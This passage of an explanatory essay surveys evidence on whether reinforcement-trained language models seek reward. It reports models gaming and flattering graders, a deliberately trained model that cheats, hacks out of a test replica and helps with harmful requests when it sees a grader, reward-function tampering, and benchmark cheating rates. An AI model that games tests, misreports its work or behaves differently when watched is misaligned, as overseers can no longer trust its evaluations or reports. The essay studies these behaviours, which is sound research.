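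This makes negative results particularly hard to interpret. When the method finds no gap, as in vigji's test of Olmo 3, the model may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the measurement became reliable, and found that models often failed to recall the documents during complicated tasks.

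The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. But it is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning made a production model more sensitive to its grader's preferences. It doesn't show that o3 had a lasting desire for reward, or that the released model behaves the same way.

### Signs of grader awareness inside Claude

A model could also think about its grader without writing the thought down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search for such thoughts during reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes and recorded the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens in each. They used a natural language autoencoder to translate each recording into a short description, and had another model judge whether the description concerned a grader.

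In around 5% of episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although nothing in the prompt had suggested one and the model never mentioned it. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Some of those prompts did mention grading, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and does not trust the exact rates. The true rate of awareness could be higher, because the 50 tokens examined are a small part of an episode.

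Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same weights, compares coding environments where the model had more opportunity to exploit an AI grader with environments where it had less. Grader awareness was more common where the opportunity was greater, and it increased there during training. Usually, the model seemed only to recognise that it would be graded.

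The translation tool's output sometimes contains fabrications, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in another way. They compared the model's internal activity on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" with its activity on longer versions that mentioned training and grading, and used the difference as a direction representing grading. The model's activity matched this direction more closely in episodes that the tool had flagged as grader-aware than in other episodes from the same environments.

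They then steered the model, pushing its activity away from that direction while it worked. The steered model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following the user's instructions. The part of its reward that depended on such behaviour also fell. Its approach to the programming mostly stayed the same.

So the model's representation of grading affected what it wrote, which observing grader awareness alone could not have shown. But the effect was mainly on presentation, and Anthropic found no large increase in misbehaviour when it suppressed the representation. Anthropic also didn't vary what the model thought its grader preferred. A model might announce that it has followed instructions whenever it expects a grader, simply out of habit. Højmark and colleagues therefore class these findings as evidence of grader awareness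 and not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

Grader awareness was low when Anthropic staff used the model for real work. But when the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the presentation habits became rarer while grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged those habits. Anthropic ran these analyses on a different version of the model, so the released one may differ.

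### A model that behaves worse when graded

Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when gaming gets much worse. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, in August 2026 they trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. It cheated on benchmarks in dozens of ways, and also hacked its way out of a replica of the situation in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

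Outside such tasks, Hacker Opus was no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do these things by telling it in the prompt that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

This contrasts with earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure code went on to give dangerous advice and praise Hitler. Training on gaming has had mixed results. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that learned to game real coding environments became misaligned on every test. More varied safety training and inoculation prompting each prevented this.

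Hacker Opus fits a broad definition of reward-seeking, because its behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being graded. But it might have learned one way of behaving for conversations and another for tests, and switched to the second whenever it noticed a grader. Contrastive documents could distinguish these explanations. Suppose Hacker Opus learned from them that the visible grader gives high marks for refusing harmful requests. It would then refuse if it were seeking reward, but would probably carry on misbehaving if it had a separate habit for tests.

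The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has proposed that only some learned behaviour transfers from graded tasks to ordinary use. On this view, reflexes such as a clickbait writing style show up everywhere because the model produces them without thinking. Plans such as breaking into a website to get a better benchmark score appear only where they serve the goal of the task. If so, good behaviour in ordinary conversations would be poor evidence of what a model does when it believes it is being graded. The theory is based partly on nostalgebraist's own use of two recent models and needs to be tested by experiment.

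John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguished automatic tests, which a model can hack, from graders that apply loose criteria, which it can only flatter or mislead. If the model treats people as graders with loose criteria, its misbehaviour towards them should be subtler.

### How often models tamper with their reward

The evidence so far is about models pleasing a grader or passing its tests. A model that wanted the reward itself should also be willing to change the reward value directly, but in the best-known experiment on this, the model rarely did.

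In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on a series of increasingly serious kinds of gaming, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function, which it had never been trained to do. Published counts of how often it did so differ. Turner gives 8 in 33,000 trials, while Anthropic's summary of the research gives 45 in 32,768, or 0.14%.

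Turner takes this as support for the view that trained models don't care about reward for its own sake. The result does count against a strong, general desire for reward in that model, which had a clear opportunity and almost never used it. But the model dates from 2024, and models are now far better at understanding their situation and at manipulating software. And if developers kept training the model in an environment where edits succeeded, reinforcement learning could strengthen the behaviour, even starting from 45 edits in 32,768 attempts.

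This result doesn't conflict with the findings about o3. The late checkpoint chose what it predicted its grader would approve of, but it wasn't offered the chance to set its own score. Approval could strongly influence a model's choices without the model aiming for the score that records it, just as a student might work hard to impress an examiner without ever thinking of altering the exam results.

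### Turner's two predictions

Turner has made two public predictions that would count against the claim if they failed. The first is that nobody will publish a credible result in which reinforcement learning spontaneously produces a "reward optimizer" by the strict standard described earlier. In brief, the model must choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, try to influence the reward signal itself, and have learned to do so from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations.

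The second prediction concerns the cause. Even if a reward optimiser appeared, it might only be acting out stories about AI systems that chase reward. To refute the second prediction, a result would have to meet all the conditions above and at least one of these:

- Researchers get the same result from a model trained without text about AI.
- The behaviour remains after they remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI by a reliable method.
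- A credible analysis shows that reinforcement learning alone produced the behaviour.

As of December 2026, no published result appears to meet the conditions for the first prediction, so the second prediction also stands. The late o3 checkpoint came from ordinary reinforcement learning, but breaking its promise both completed the task and satisfied the grader, so the experiment didn't make it choose between reward and the task. It did make such a choice when it answered 4 to a request for an odd number, but one example is far from showing a rate of 70% across varied settings.

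The models from Redwood Research come closer, because they learned through reinforcement learning to edit the files that determined their reward instead of doing the intended task. As with the overwritten timer described earlier, whether this counts as influencing the reward signal depends on where one draws the boundary of the reward function. These models also haven't had to choose repeatedly, in many kinds of task, between a useful result with no reward and a reward with no useful result.

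Hacker Opus is a less convincing candidate for a reward-seeker produced by ordinary training, because choosing the most flawed environments available is not standard. The models in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* don't qualify, because they were trained on demonstrations of reward hacking. These were 1,073 short dialogues in which an assistant games a stated measure of success, with harmful examples filtered out. The models went on to exploit new reward functions and seek reward in other ways. This fits Turner's view that a developer could easily make a reward-seeker on purpose, but it doesn't show that ordinary training makes one by accident.

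The predictions are a demanding test of Turner's claim about reward, but testing them would not establish whether models are safe to rely on. Both predictions would still hold if a model like the late o3 checkpoint deceived its supervisor whenever it thought the grader would approve.

### Lower rates of gaming in the newest models

Models from some developers now game their tasks much less often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a 25-scenario benchmark by the AI security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the models tested, 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. Several models from other developers, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, were above 10%.

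OpenAI also ran GPT-6 Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement over a weak baseline, since METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

Even an agent that games 0.8% of its opportunities has about a 55% chance of doing so at least once in 100, if each opportunity is independent of the others. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%.

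The rates may be lower because training removed the habit of gaming or gave the models a stronger commitment to doing what users ask. Training may also have taught them that graders now look for gaming and penalise it, in which case a reward-seeker would stop gaming to get more reward. The late o3 checkpoint behaved this way when it came to believe that its grader rewarded honesty, with its rate of promise-breaking falling to 9%. OpenAI warns that its results are harder to interpret because models can tell when they are being evaluated.

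Researchers could test this by training two copies of a new model on different documents. The first copy would train on documents in which graders give full marks to programs that game the tests, but users object to such programs. The second would train on documents in which graders penalise gaming and users don't mind it. If both copies gamed about 0.8% of their tasks, and further checks showed that they had recalled the documents while they worked, the low rate would not depend on what the model thinks graders want. If the first copy gamed far more often than the second, the original model's good behaviour would depend on expecting graders to disapprove of cheating.
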